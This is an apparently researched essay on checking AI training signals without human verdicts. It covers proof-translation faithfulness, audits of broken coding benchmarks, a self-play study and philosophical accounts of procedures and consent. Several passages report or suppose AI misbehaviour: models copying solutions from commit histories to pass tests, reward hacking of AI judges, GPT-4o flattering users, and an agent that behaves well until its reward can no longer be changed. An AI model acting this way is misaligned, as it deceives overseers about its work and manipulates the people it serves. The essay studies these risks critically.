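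Flattery has no effect on the kernel, and people can look for bugs in it as they can in Go scoring software. But the kernel only checks proofs of formal statements, and mathematicians mostly state their theorems in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the theorems or judge an AI system's translation.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For a function f on a set K, this means:

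there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Suppose the translator swaps the two halves:

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

The swapped version is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A system could prove it in one line and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the original theorem would still be unproved. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, mistranslations that remain provable are the most likely to occur in practice. Once a wrong statement is in a shared library, other proofs may rely on it.

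The faithful translation also has to say that K is not empty. The English sentence leaves this out because mathematicians take it for granted, but without it the formal statement is false. A good translator therefore has to work out what the author meant but didn't write.

The kernel can help expose some bad translations. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes translations that turn a valid statement into a false one and others that silently repair an invalid statement. A formal proof or disproof of the translation can reveal both errors if someone knows whether the original was valid. *FaithformBench* uses the term *semantic drift* for translations that do neither but still change the meaning, as in the swapped theorem. Finding drift requires comparing meanings. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a test for this from 460 items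 with 4,982 annotated links between phrases in the two languages. They had to specify the interpretation and assumptions behind each label, because otherwise it may be unclear whether a translation is right.

This is still well worth the effort for a mathematician with one important conjecture. She can spend a week making sure that the formal statement matches what she means, and a system can then try to prove it a million times without her judging any of the attempts. It is less worthwhile when the system also chooses the statements, because it can then earn rewards by proving things that nobody needed to know. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) opens with the remark that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly", but Lean cannot check whether a proof does this.

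### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks whether it does what it should. Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases someone thought of. OpenAI has audited two well-known sets of tests, and the results were discouraging.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real bug in open-source Python software. The model is given a description of the bug, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the original human repair. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of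 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole set, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks are faulty.

Most of the faulty tests were too strict. One required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Others tested for more than the task asked. In one case, the original repair had fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

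OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If those counts are right, a model that scored 80.3% must have gotten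 at least 8 to 14 points of its score from broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lax and passed incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Lax tests would probably do more harm in training than strict ones. When Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a checking program, rejecting good answers mostly delayed learning, but accepting bad ones could stop or reverse it.

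Models can also cheat on a test without tampering with it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The tests correctly passed the copied code, but the models had not done the work the tests were supposed to measure.

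The audits also support using tests. A faulty test fails the same correct program every time, so engineers can find the fault, explain it to each other and repair it. Checking the test against the task's requirements takes human judgement, but usually an easy one. Still, OpenAI has partly gone back to human verdicts because it could not trust its tests. For future evaluations it points to GDPval, where trained reviewers grade whole pieces of work, an approach it calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

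### When the system writes both the task and the answer

A system that trains itself soon needs more tasks than people can write. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied which mistakes survive when a model sets its own tasks and a computer supplies the answers by running code.

One small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, served as both task writer and solver. As the task writer, it produced a one-sentence specification, a program to carry it out and an input. As the solver, it received only the specification and the input, and predicted the output eight times. It then trained on the attempts that matched the answer key, but only for tasks it had solved between one and seven times out of eight.

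Before the loop began, Chauhan and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count the "k-th smallest" item from zero, so that its second smallest was really the third. They also tracked two mistakes about Python that the model already made. For example, it predicted that 54.5 would round to 55, but Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the result is 54. In these tasks the solver saw the program itself.

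| Mistake | Where the answer key comes from | Answers with the mistake before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most n" leaves out n | The model's own program | 75–92% | 81–88% |
| "At most n" leaves out n | A program by the original model | 75–92% | 26–61% |
| "k-th smallest" counts from zero | A program by the original model | 100% | 96% |
| Halves round away from zero | Running the program shown | 61–62% | 4% |
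| Wrong rule for dividing negative numbers | Running the program shown | 41–42% | 6–10% |

The figure of 96% comes from a single run of six rounds, and the others come from two or four runs of three rounds.

Both mistakes about Python became rare because running a program shows what Python does, but it doesn't show what "at most" means. In all 431 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues could check in the first round of one run, the model had written its misreading of "at most" into the program, and the computer ran the program as written. A gate like the one Pu and colleagues used would have admitted these tasks, because a program with this mistake still prints the same output every time.

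The second row shows the effect of an independent answer key. For each specification, Chauhan and colleagues had the original model, without the planted misreadings, write its own program. The share of correct answers rose from 3–5% to 23–58%, and reached 88% in a run they extended to six rounds.

The same kind of key barely affected the "k-th smallest" misreading, because the solver almost never gave the right answer. Usually none of its eight attempts at a task matched the key, so the filter dropped the task. If the solver were right once in 200 attempts, only about 4% of such tasks would get a match. In another run the misreading fell to 61%, and Chauhan and colleagues do not know why.

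The successful correction also introduced a new mistake. When the list contained no item equal to the limit, the model increasingly counted the next one above it, such as a price of 17 when the limit was 16. In the run that reached 88%, it counted too many items on 46% of such lists, up from 7%. The old misreading had never caused errors on these lists, so a developer who tested only for that mistake would have seen a near-perfect repair. The task writer had produced such lists in only 4 of 10,924 tasks, so training did little to favor the correct rule over the new wrong one.

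Chauhan and colleagues then asked the task writer for lists without the limit, but it produced none in 2,061 tasks. It often changed the specification instead, sometimes by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". That clause makes the misreading the correct answer, so an independent program that follows the specification will give the same answer.

The study used one small model, and planted mistakes may be more rigid than natural ones. The independent key was also unusually good, because the researchers knew its author did not share the planted misreadings. A developer would normally have to guess which other model is free of a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

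The researchers also decided what "at most" means. They took the usual reading as correct by convention without testing it on other readers, which seems fine, since hardly anyone would disagree. But if the specification asked for a fair summary, the two readings might be two people's views of fairness, and an independent model would only add a third.

### Measured consequences

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn mainly from *grounded* rewards, which come from an action's effects, rather than from an expert's verdict in advance. No program can tell whether health advice is good by examining the text, but a watch can measure a person's heart rate after they follow it. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. They also list profit, visits and likes as possible signals. People can provide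 grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

If its rewards came from measured results, an agent could discover an exercise plan that works but that every trainer would have dismissed. Andrej Karpathy also sees promise in training environments where models act and experience the consequences. But he has called reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*.

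Measurements are easy to game because they match what people want only under normal conditions. Resting heart rate falls as people get fitter, but also when they take certain drugs. A company can raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs. User retention, the share of users who come back, rises when an app is useful, but also when people cannot stop using it. In all these cases the measurement is accurate. An agent that can influence the measuring can also make it inaccurate, for example by persuading the user to strap a step counter to a dog.

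Some of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list are human verdicts. A like records someone's opinion, and a human examiner may have marked an exam. The thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update came from people who had read the answers, but those ratings still helped produce a chatbot that flattered its users.

Silver and Sutton do not propose to maximise one signal. In their sketch, a neural network sets the reward by selecting and combining signals to suit the user's goal. In the simplest version, it would be a weighted sum:

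reward = w₁ × (heart rate score) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken) + …

The agent learns to maximise this reward, while a second, slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. A little human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning. If an agent pursued some goal too far, such as making paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it did much damage. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games them. They concede that this method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

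Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, reply that this leaves the central problem unsolved. They argue that whatever weights the reward gives to heart rate, sleep and steps, a very capable agent's best plan might be to force the user to exercise. The slower process only chooses among these possible rewards, so it cannot solve the problem if all of them are unsafe. Adding the user's satisfaction as a signal does not help much, because the agent then has a reason to manipulate what the user reports.

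How worrying this is depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can only send messages will at worst become a nuisance, and its developers can change the reward. The critics agree that such corrections work today and will continue to for a while, but they expect them to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat a change to its reward as an obstacle. Such an agent could behave well until nobody was able to change the reward. Rewarding only the next hour's results would weaken the motive to do this, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from these agents.

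The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will notice a bad reward in time, and neither side has an experiment that settles it. Silver and Sutton are fairly confident that people often will, but they also write that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Even without the alarming scenario, the proposal does not replace human evaluation. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the human feedback can be viewed as the agent's overall objective, and the measured reward as something the system constructs to achieve it. The final check is then the user's satisfaction. Users have the advantage of judging after the consequences, but they may be very satisfied because the agent has persuaded them or made them dependent.

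### Written rubrics

When nothing useful can be measured, a developer can list what a good answer should contain and have a language model award points for each item. This rubric splits a vague question into narrower ones, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which items or points to object to.

*FaithSieve* (2026) uses a rubric for the translation problem in mathematics. A language model compares a Lean statement with the proof step it is supposed to express. The model gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for criteria such as whether both concern the same objects and whether each implication runs in the same direction. So even with an exact proof checker, verification may depend on a language model's assessment of whether the statement being checked is the right one.

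A rubric for fair summaries of family disputes might give three points for presenting both sides, three for using neutral language, three for inventing no quotations and one for staying under 200 words. A summary that leaves out the brother's illness could still score ten out of ten. The developer could add a point for mentioning illness, but this would help only with disputes where someone is ill. A more general item, such as "includes the facts a reader needs to judge each side", covers every case but leaves the choice of those facts to the model. Choosing them is most of judging fairness, which the rubric was supposed to divide into simpler checks.

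Points gained on one item can also make up for points lost on another. A summary with an invented quotation can still get seven points and beat an honest one that gets six. *FaithSieve* prevents this by requiring every critical score, as well as the total, to exceed a threshold, but this also rejects more good work. If a good answer has a 95% chance of passing each of four items independently, it passes all four only 81% of the time. Rejecting good work gives an advantage to anything that has learned to please the judge, as with the persuasive answers that overtook the good ones in repeated training.

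A rubric does not ensure that judges agree. The three psychiatrists who scored AI replies on mental health used a shared one, but their scores still had little in common. AI judges may be more consistent, but they share weaknesses that a system can learn to exploit. Chauhan and colleagues cite a finding that, in self-play against AI judges without reference answers, wrong answers that passed one judge also passed judges from other model families. Changing the judge may therefore not reveal the problem.

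### Judging the check instead of the answers

In each of these methods, people judge how answers are checked instead of the answers themselves. They decide which theorem to prove, what a program should do, which measurements matter and what earns points. Rawls's distinction fits this well, because the developer justifies a practice once and the individual verdicts then follow from it.

The main gain from replacing human verdicts is more time for each decision. Judging a million summaries at one minute each takes about 16,700 hours. If a developer spent only 1% of that time on a rubric with 20 items, each item would get more than eight hours. That is enough to consult people who would be affected, try the item on difficult cases and publish it for criticism. People also make these decisions before training starts, when the system has had no chance to influence them.

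A check can be faulty even after careful review. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of the tasks were still faulty. These faults are systematic because every attempt goes through the same check. Unlike a fixed check, a human rater can give a kind but clumsy letter credit for something nobody thought to put in a rubric.

People also have to choose the check before they know what the system will do. Hart described this difficulty with his rule against vehicles in a park, whose drafters had never thought about electric toy cars. Officials could decide about the toy car when it arrived, but a system in training may exploit a gap in the rubric thousands of times before anyone looks.

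Developers can revise a check when they see it fail, as OpenAI did when it dropped its coding tests. But AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games without anyone having to revise the rules of Go. A rubric for fair summaries would need many revisions, and each would depend on a person recognising that a summary with a perfect score is unfair.

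## Whether any value-laden task has an incorruptible final check

Someone who notices that a summary with a perfect score is unfair is giving another human verdict, which other people can also doubt. In Go, the rules settle such doubts. Human verdicts cannot replace rules on value-laden tasks if those doubts never end, but if a human verdict settles even one such task, the case against human evaluation needs an exception.

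The case can take the form of a dilemma:

- If a human verdict constitutes success, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, then whatever changes the verdict changes what success is, and flattering the rater is a way of winning.
- If the verdict tracks success, it can be wrong. Finding out takes a further check, which is another verdict and can be wrong as well.

A verdict can constitute success and still be open to abuse if it counts only under certain conditions. Searle's formula for constitutive rules is "X counts as Y in context C", and the context can exclude manipulation. Saying "I do" at a wedding makes someone married, but not if they say it at gunpoint. The gunman changes what the groom says without changing what counts as a marriage. Someone still has to find out whether the conditions held, and they can get that wrong. In Go, the conditions are that the players made legal moves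 and the game ended, which a program can check.

The second half leaves out further checks that don't depend on opinion. A rater may wrongly believe that a quotation is genuine, for example, but a text search will show whether it is.

A counterexample would therefore be a verdict that settles a value-laden matter, under conditions that people can check without making another value judgement.

### Cakes, trials and bets

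Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In *perfect procedural justice*, a standard independent of the procedure defines the right result, and the procedure is sure to meet it. In his example, one member of a group cuts a cake and takes the last piece, so the cutter makes the slices equal to get as much as possible.

The procedure needs no judge, because greed leads the person cutting the cake, who takes the last slice, to make the slices equal. Debate similarly uses each side's wish to win to bring out the truth. But Rawls assumes that equal slices are fair. If one guest hasn't eaten for two days, the procedure still produces equal slices, and whether that is fair is the value-laden part of the question. Rawls also thinks that perfect procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

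A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. The right result is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no set of legal rules always achieves this. An innocent man may go to prison even if everyone followed the rules carefully. Rating summaries is like this if some summaries are fairer than others, whatever the raters think.

In *pure procedural justice*, there is no separate standard for judging the result, and a fair procedure makes its result fair. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose three friends start with £100 each, make a series of fair bets, and end up with £240, £60 and nothing. That division is fair, or at least not unfair. The same would be true of any other division of the £300 that the bets had produced. The bets must have an expected gain of zero, everyone must enter them voluntarily, and nobody may cheat.

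This is the best place to look for a counterexample, because a pure procedure cannot arrive at the wrong answer. But it differs from Go in two ways that matter for training. First, a Go scorer needs only the final board, while someone judging whether the friends' money is fairly divided has to know how it changed hands, since bets and theft can leave each of them with the same amount.

Rawls also insists that a pure procedure "must actually be carried out". A result isn't fair merely because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any result. So a prediction cannot replace the procedure. If a polling company could forecast every election perfectly, its forecasts still wouldn't put anyone in office. A reward model also only predicts verdicts, so even if the real verdicts constituted success, a system trained on the predictions would be learning from something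 that only tracks those verdicts. The developer could hold a real vote on the finished system, but that would give only one verdict rather than millions.

### A lottery for school places

Suppose 40 children apply for ten places at a school, and the school settles who gets in by drawing lots. A parent can't object that a child who lost the draw deserved a place more, because the school never claimed to be choosing the most deserving.

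Each child must have one ticket and the same chance, and nobody may tamper with the draw. Parents can check most of this without making value judgements, by comparing the tickets with the list of applicants and watching someone draw numbered balls. A single result is weak evidence of tampering, because the organiser's daughter would get a place in one honest draw out of four. If the organiser's five children each got a place in five different years, the chance of that in honest draws would be (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and parents would have good reason to inspect the balls.

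A lottery comes close to a final check that nobody can corrupt without leaving evidence. But someone must first make the value-laden decisions about who may apply and whether chance is a good way to choose. For example, few people would use a lottery to decide whether a kidney goes to a patient who will die this week or to one who can safely wait a year.

It is also useless as a training signal. All results of a fair draw are equally fair, so none deserves a higher reward, and there is no skill to learn. A system that learned to get a particular result more often would have learned to rig the lottery.

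### Elections and panels of raters

An election also settles who takes office by counting votes under the rules, even if the loser would have governed better. If raters had the same authority as voters, a developer could accept their verdicts without asking whether they were correct.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, considers when human raters might have the final say. On the *extension* model, raters apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge, and the developers may overrule them. On the *evidence* model, raters supply information about some fact, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. On the *authority* model, raters act as a "mini-legislature", and their decision binds the developers because of who the raters are, not what they know.

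A lone rater has no such authority, according to Coyne. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to follow its decisions. But the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That screening makes sense on the extension model, but raters chosen for agreeing with the researchers could hardly have this authority.

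Coyne would use the authority model for political controversies, for example to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed subject. This seems to be an exception to the dilemma. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, a properly chosen panel can decide it, and no one can show that the panel was mistaken.

The exception has limits. Coyne says that a panel's view of harmfulness must still be a reasonable one, so someone has to judge whether it is. Coyne also mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to obey partly because juries are chosen at random and partly because they tend to find the truth. A panel's authority can fail to the extent that it depends on finding the truth. Most of what a chatbot does also isn't a matter for a vote. A panel could legitimately decide that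 a chatbot should be frank with grieving people, but a particular letter of condolence could still be clumsy.

Officials can recount ballots and compare the number of votes with the register, but judging whether the campaign was fair is much harder. Unlike a Go player, who should not try to influence the scorer, candidates ought to try to influence voters, since an election without any persuasion would be worse. Election rules therefore have to separate acceptable persuasion from manipulation.

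The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people mostly through the number of claims they made. A ban on false claims would require someone to decide which claims are false, and making many true but one-sided claims would still be legal. A recount would not show whether votes were won this way. The problem is manageable in real elections partly because they happen every few years and opponents and journalists are watching. A system in training would in effect run millions of campaigns and keep whatever tactics won votes.

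### Ordering dinner

A woman in a restaurant orders the risotto. The waiter should bring it even if he thinks the fish is better, because her order settles what she gets. Halfway through the meal, she may say she should have had the fish. This makes sense only if her order could have been a mistake about what she would enjoy.

A diner's choice defines success for a waiter, but it is only evidence of success for an app that recommends dishes. If she orders the risotto, a waiter who brings it has filled the order correctly, and anyone can check this by comparing the plate with the order. The app's task is to help her eat well. If its developers reward it for orders, it may learn to describe mushrooms as "hand-foraged" because more people then order them. Those orders would be genuine, but people might eat worse as a result.

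A diner's order is also valid only under certain conditions. The menu shouldn't omit walnuts from a dish's description when the diner is allergic to them, and her companions shouldn't bully her out of ordering dessert. People don't worry much about other influences because little is at stake. A waiter who praises the expensive special hasn't invalidated anyone's order, and nobody needs to work out how much praise would be too much. That question would be harder to ignore if an app reworded the menu for each of a million diners and recorded which wording worked.

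### Consent to surgery

Consent is the most difficult case for the view that a human verdict can only be an opinion. Cutting someone open is normally a serious crime, but a surgeon may do it if the patient agrees. If she refuses, the surgeon may not, even if refusing is a terrible idea. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes this as a power to permit acts that would otherwise violate a person's rights. The patient's agreement helps make the operation permissible, rather than predicting or reporting that it is.

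A patient's free consent gives the surgeon permission to operate, but it is only evidence that the operation is the right treatment. A system that helps patients choose the right treatment is therefore doing a different task from one that obtains permission. Many patients later regret an operation they freely agreed to, but the surgeon still had permission to perform it.

The patient's consent must also be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions: the patient must be sufficiently able to decide, informed, and acting voluntarily. In the United States, a lack of informed consent can help establish negligence or battery.

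The signature is the easiest part of informed consent to check. Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues (2019), in *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?*, interviewed patients at nine Italian hospitals after surgery. About 85% had received a written consent form, and all of them had signed it, personally or through a delegate.

Other studies asked what patients knew. In *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients*, from a hospital in Lahore, almost every file contained a signed form, but only 64% of patients said they had fully understood the information, and only four in 50 had heard anything about the risks. For *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?*, Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016) questioned 400 patients in Ankara on the third day after surgery. About 26% knew the name of their operation, and 52% did not.

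Sometimes a relative signs the consent form instead of the patient. *Perceptions and practices regarding the process of obtaining informed consent* covers 101 operations, and relatives had signed for 86 of them. Only three of the 15 patients who signed for themselves had heard about possible complications, compared with 51 of the 86 relatives.

These studies don't establish how often consent was invalid. Patients forget things after an operation, and someone can understand that a surgeon will remove her gallbladder without knowing the word "cholecystectomy". Most of the samples also come from single hospitals. But *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients have a limited understanding of what they agree to. If people sign equally often whether or not they understand, a signature has a Youden's index of zero as a test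 of understanding. Nobody can calculate the real index from these samples, because they leave out patients who refused surgery. Among patients who had surgery, though, a signature seems to have been very weak evidence of understanding.

A hospital could use a better test, such as asking the patient to explain the operation in her own words, but then someone has to judge the explanation. A computer could mark a multiple-choice quiz, but someone has to choose the questions. A 1% risk of a numb fingertip is a detail to most people but might be decisive for a violinist. Philosophers also disagree about whether a patient has to understand the facts or the surgeon only has to disclose them.

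Pressure is even harder to test for. Threats are easy to recognise, but the same words can be good advice to one person and unfair pressure to another, depending on their state of mind. A surgeon can truthfully tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive the operation or that 10 in 100 die, and the patient may well answer differently depending on which she hears. Neither wording is obviously neutral. She may also feel pressure from a daughter sitting beside her who plainly hopes she will agree.

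If the hospital asks the patient whether she felt pressured, it gets another verdict from the person the pressure would have affected. A second doctor can give an opinion but was not in the room. A court can rule on the matter years later, but its ruling, like that of Hart's scorer, can be final and still be wrong.

Suppose a developer trained a system to obtain patients' consent and rewarded it only if the patient said yes, passed a quiz, and said yes again the next day. Over 100,000 conversations, the system could learn when people are most agreeable, what order to present the risks in, and how to coach someone for the quiz. Its patients would all meet the three conditions. If the developer added a fourth, the system would train on that as well.

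Ordinary consent works fairly well despite all this, probably because most surgeons are not trying to maximise the number of people who say yes. They may hope for a yes, but they can accept a refusal, and many want the patient to understand. A patient's consent is a good check on a surgeon like that, but a much weaker one on a system that training has selected for getting people to say yes.

So the first half of the dilemma is wrong about consent, since a yes obtained by deception doesn't count as success. But people can be mistaken about whether deception or pressure occurred, and deciding whether it did takes judgement about what a person needs to know and how much influence is too much.

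### What people would say under good conditions

Another reply is that the standard was always what people *would* approve of under the right conditions, not what they actually say. A good summary might be one they would approve of if they had read the article, had plenty of time, and were neither tired nor flattered. Philosophers call this kind of account *response-dependent* because it explains a property by the reactions of certain people. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) counts ideal-observer theories as response-dependent. These theories appeal to the reactions of an imagined judge, usually a fully informed and impartial one.

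Colour is the standard comparison. On one view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. It looks nearly black under a green lamp, but the lamp hasn't changed its colour. Similarly, flattering a rater wouldn't change what the rater would say under good conditions, so it wouldn't turn a bad summary into a good one. This account avoids the first half of the dilemma and still lets success depend on people.

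Defining success as the verdict people would give under good conditions doesn't give a developer a verdict to train on. Let V(x, c) be the verdict people give on a summary x under conditions c, and let c* be the good conditions, so that success is V(x, c*). The developer can collect verdicts only under actual conditions, perhaps from raters who have three minutes and no copy of the article. These verdicts may differ from V(x, c*), so they are tracking verdicts. No survey can collect V(x, c*), because nobody is fully informed and perfectly impartial, and anyone who claims to know what an ideal judge would say is offering an ordinary opinion.

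This hardly matters for tomatoes, since people can carry them into daylight, which they can describe without mentioning red. It is much harder to describe an impartial reader of a family quarrel without saying what is fair. Such a reader gives the brother's illness the weight it deserves, and the raters disagreed about how much weight that is.

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) also asks defenders of these theories why good conditions should matter at all. On a response-dependent theory, people's responses determine the truth. This undermines the natural answer, that people are better at finding the truth when they are calm and well informed, because that answer assumes a truth already there for them to find. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's later reply to a critic, observes that defenders of these theories rarely let all of our actual responses count.

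One possible defence is that people want things as they really are, so better information reveals what they wanted all along. This works well for a diner who didn't know a dish contained walnuts, but less well if learning more would change what someone cares about. A developer doesn't have to settle the argument, though, because on either view raters' actual verdicts are fallible evidence, whether of an independent truth or of a hypothetical judgement.

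The idea of good conditions still gives a developer a reason to let raters read the article, take their time and judge without talking to the chatbot, and to trust the judgments they then make more than their earlier ones. Courts improve trials in much the same way. But a developer cannot use the idea to determine when conditions are good enough to make further doubt pointless.

### Clear goals and the values they replace

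In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) writes that "in games, values are easy". Players know exactly what their goal is and how well they have met it, which is a relief from ordinary life. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews C. Thi Nguyen*, he explains that points come with explicit, mechanical rules, while parenting, research and being a spouse do not.

People can be tempted to bring this clarity into the rest of their lives. Nguyen calls it *value capture* when a simplified version of someone's rich or still developing values, often a number, takes over their decisions. He describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with their friends because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

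The simplification usually has a purpose. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter about land in England, which people once measured in *hides*. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Only people with local knowledge could say how large a hide was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can administer it. But if a king gives every soldier ten acres, some may not get enough land to live on. A developer who replaces "fair" with a list of items that a machine can count makes a similar exchange.

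People can give up the richer value voluntarily. They buy fitness trackers because they want the motivation. Nguyen compares this with accepting the licence agreement for a phone, where the buyer agrees to the whole package and controls none of its details. Someone may validly consent to a standard that suits them badly.

Nguyen's main objection is that people need to adjust their values to their own lives, and a standard measure prevents this. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead and to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home happy. The scale had measured his progress correctly, and the change was a step backwards by its standard. He could improve his goal only because he treated his misery as a reason to change it.

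If Nguyen is right, the lack of a final check is partly a feature of values. If nothing could overrule a standard, nobody could correct it after finding out what it was like to live by it. Go doesn't need this kind of correction, because a player who finds the game tedious can stop playing but has not discovered that surrounding territory was the wrong way to win.

That doesn't excuse the ordinary faults of human evaluation. A rater who misses an invented quotation because they are tired late in the afternoon has made a mistake, not refined the idea of fairness. Nguyen also accepts that clear targets are sometimes worth having. He believes that for vaccination or carbon emissions, the benefits of a shared, precise goal can outweigh what it leaves out. Someone can also use a step count for a few months, ask whether it has made them healthier or happier, and drop it if it hasn't. He doesn't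 count this as value capture, because the person still judges the step count by the richer values of health and happiness.

His account is weaker when people's values are influenced by an AI system that trains on their reactions. He relies on how life feels under a given goal, treating interest and engagement as good signs and boredom as a bad one. A chatbot that trains on user satisfaction can learn to produce interest and engagement directly. The people who enjoyed OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o were getting that kind of positive feedback. A climber who feels restored after a day on the rocks has better evidence, because the rocks don't adapt to his reactions.
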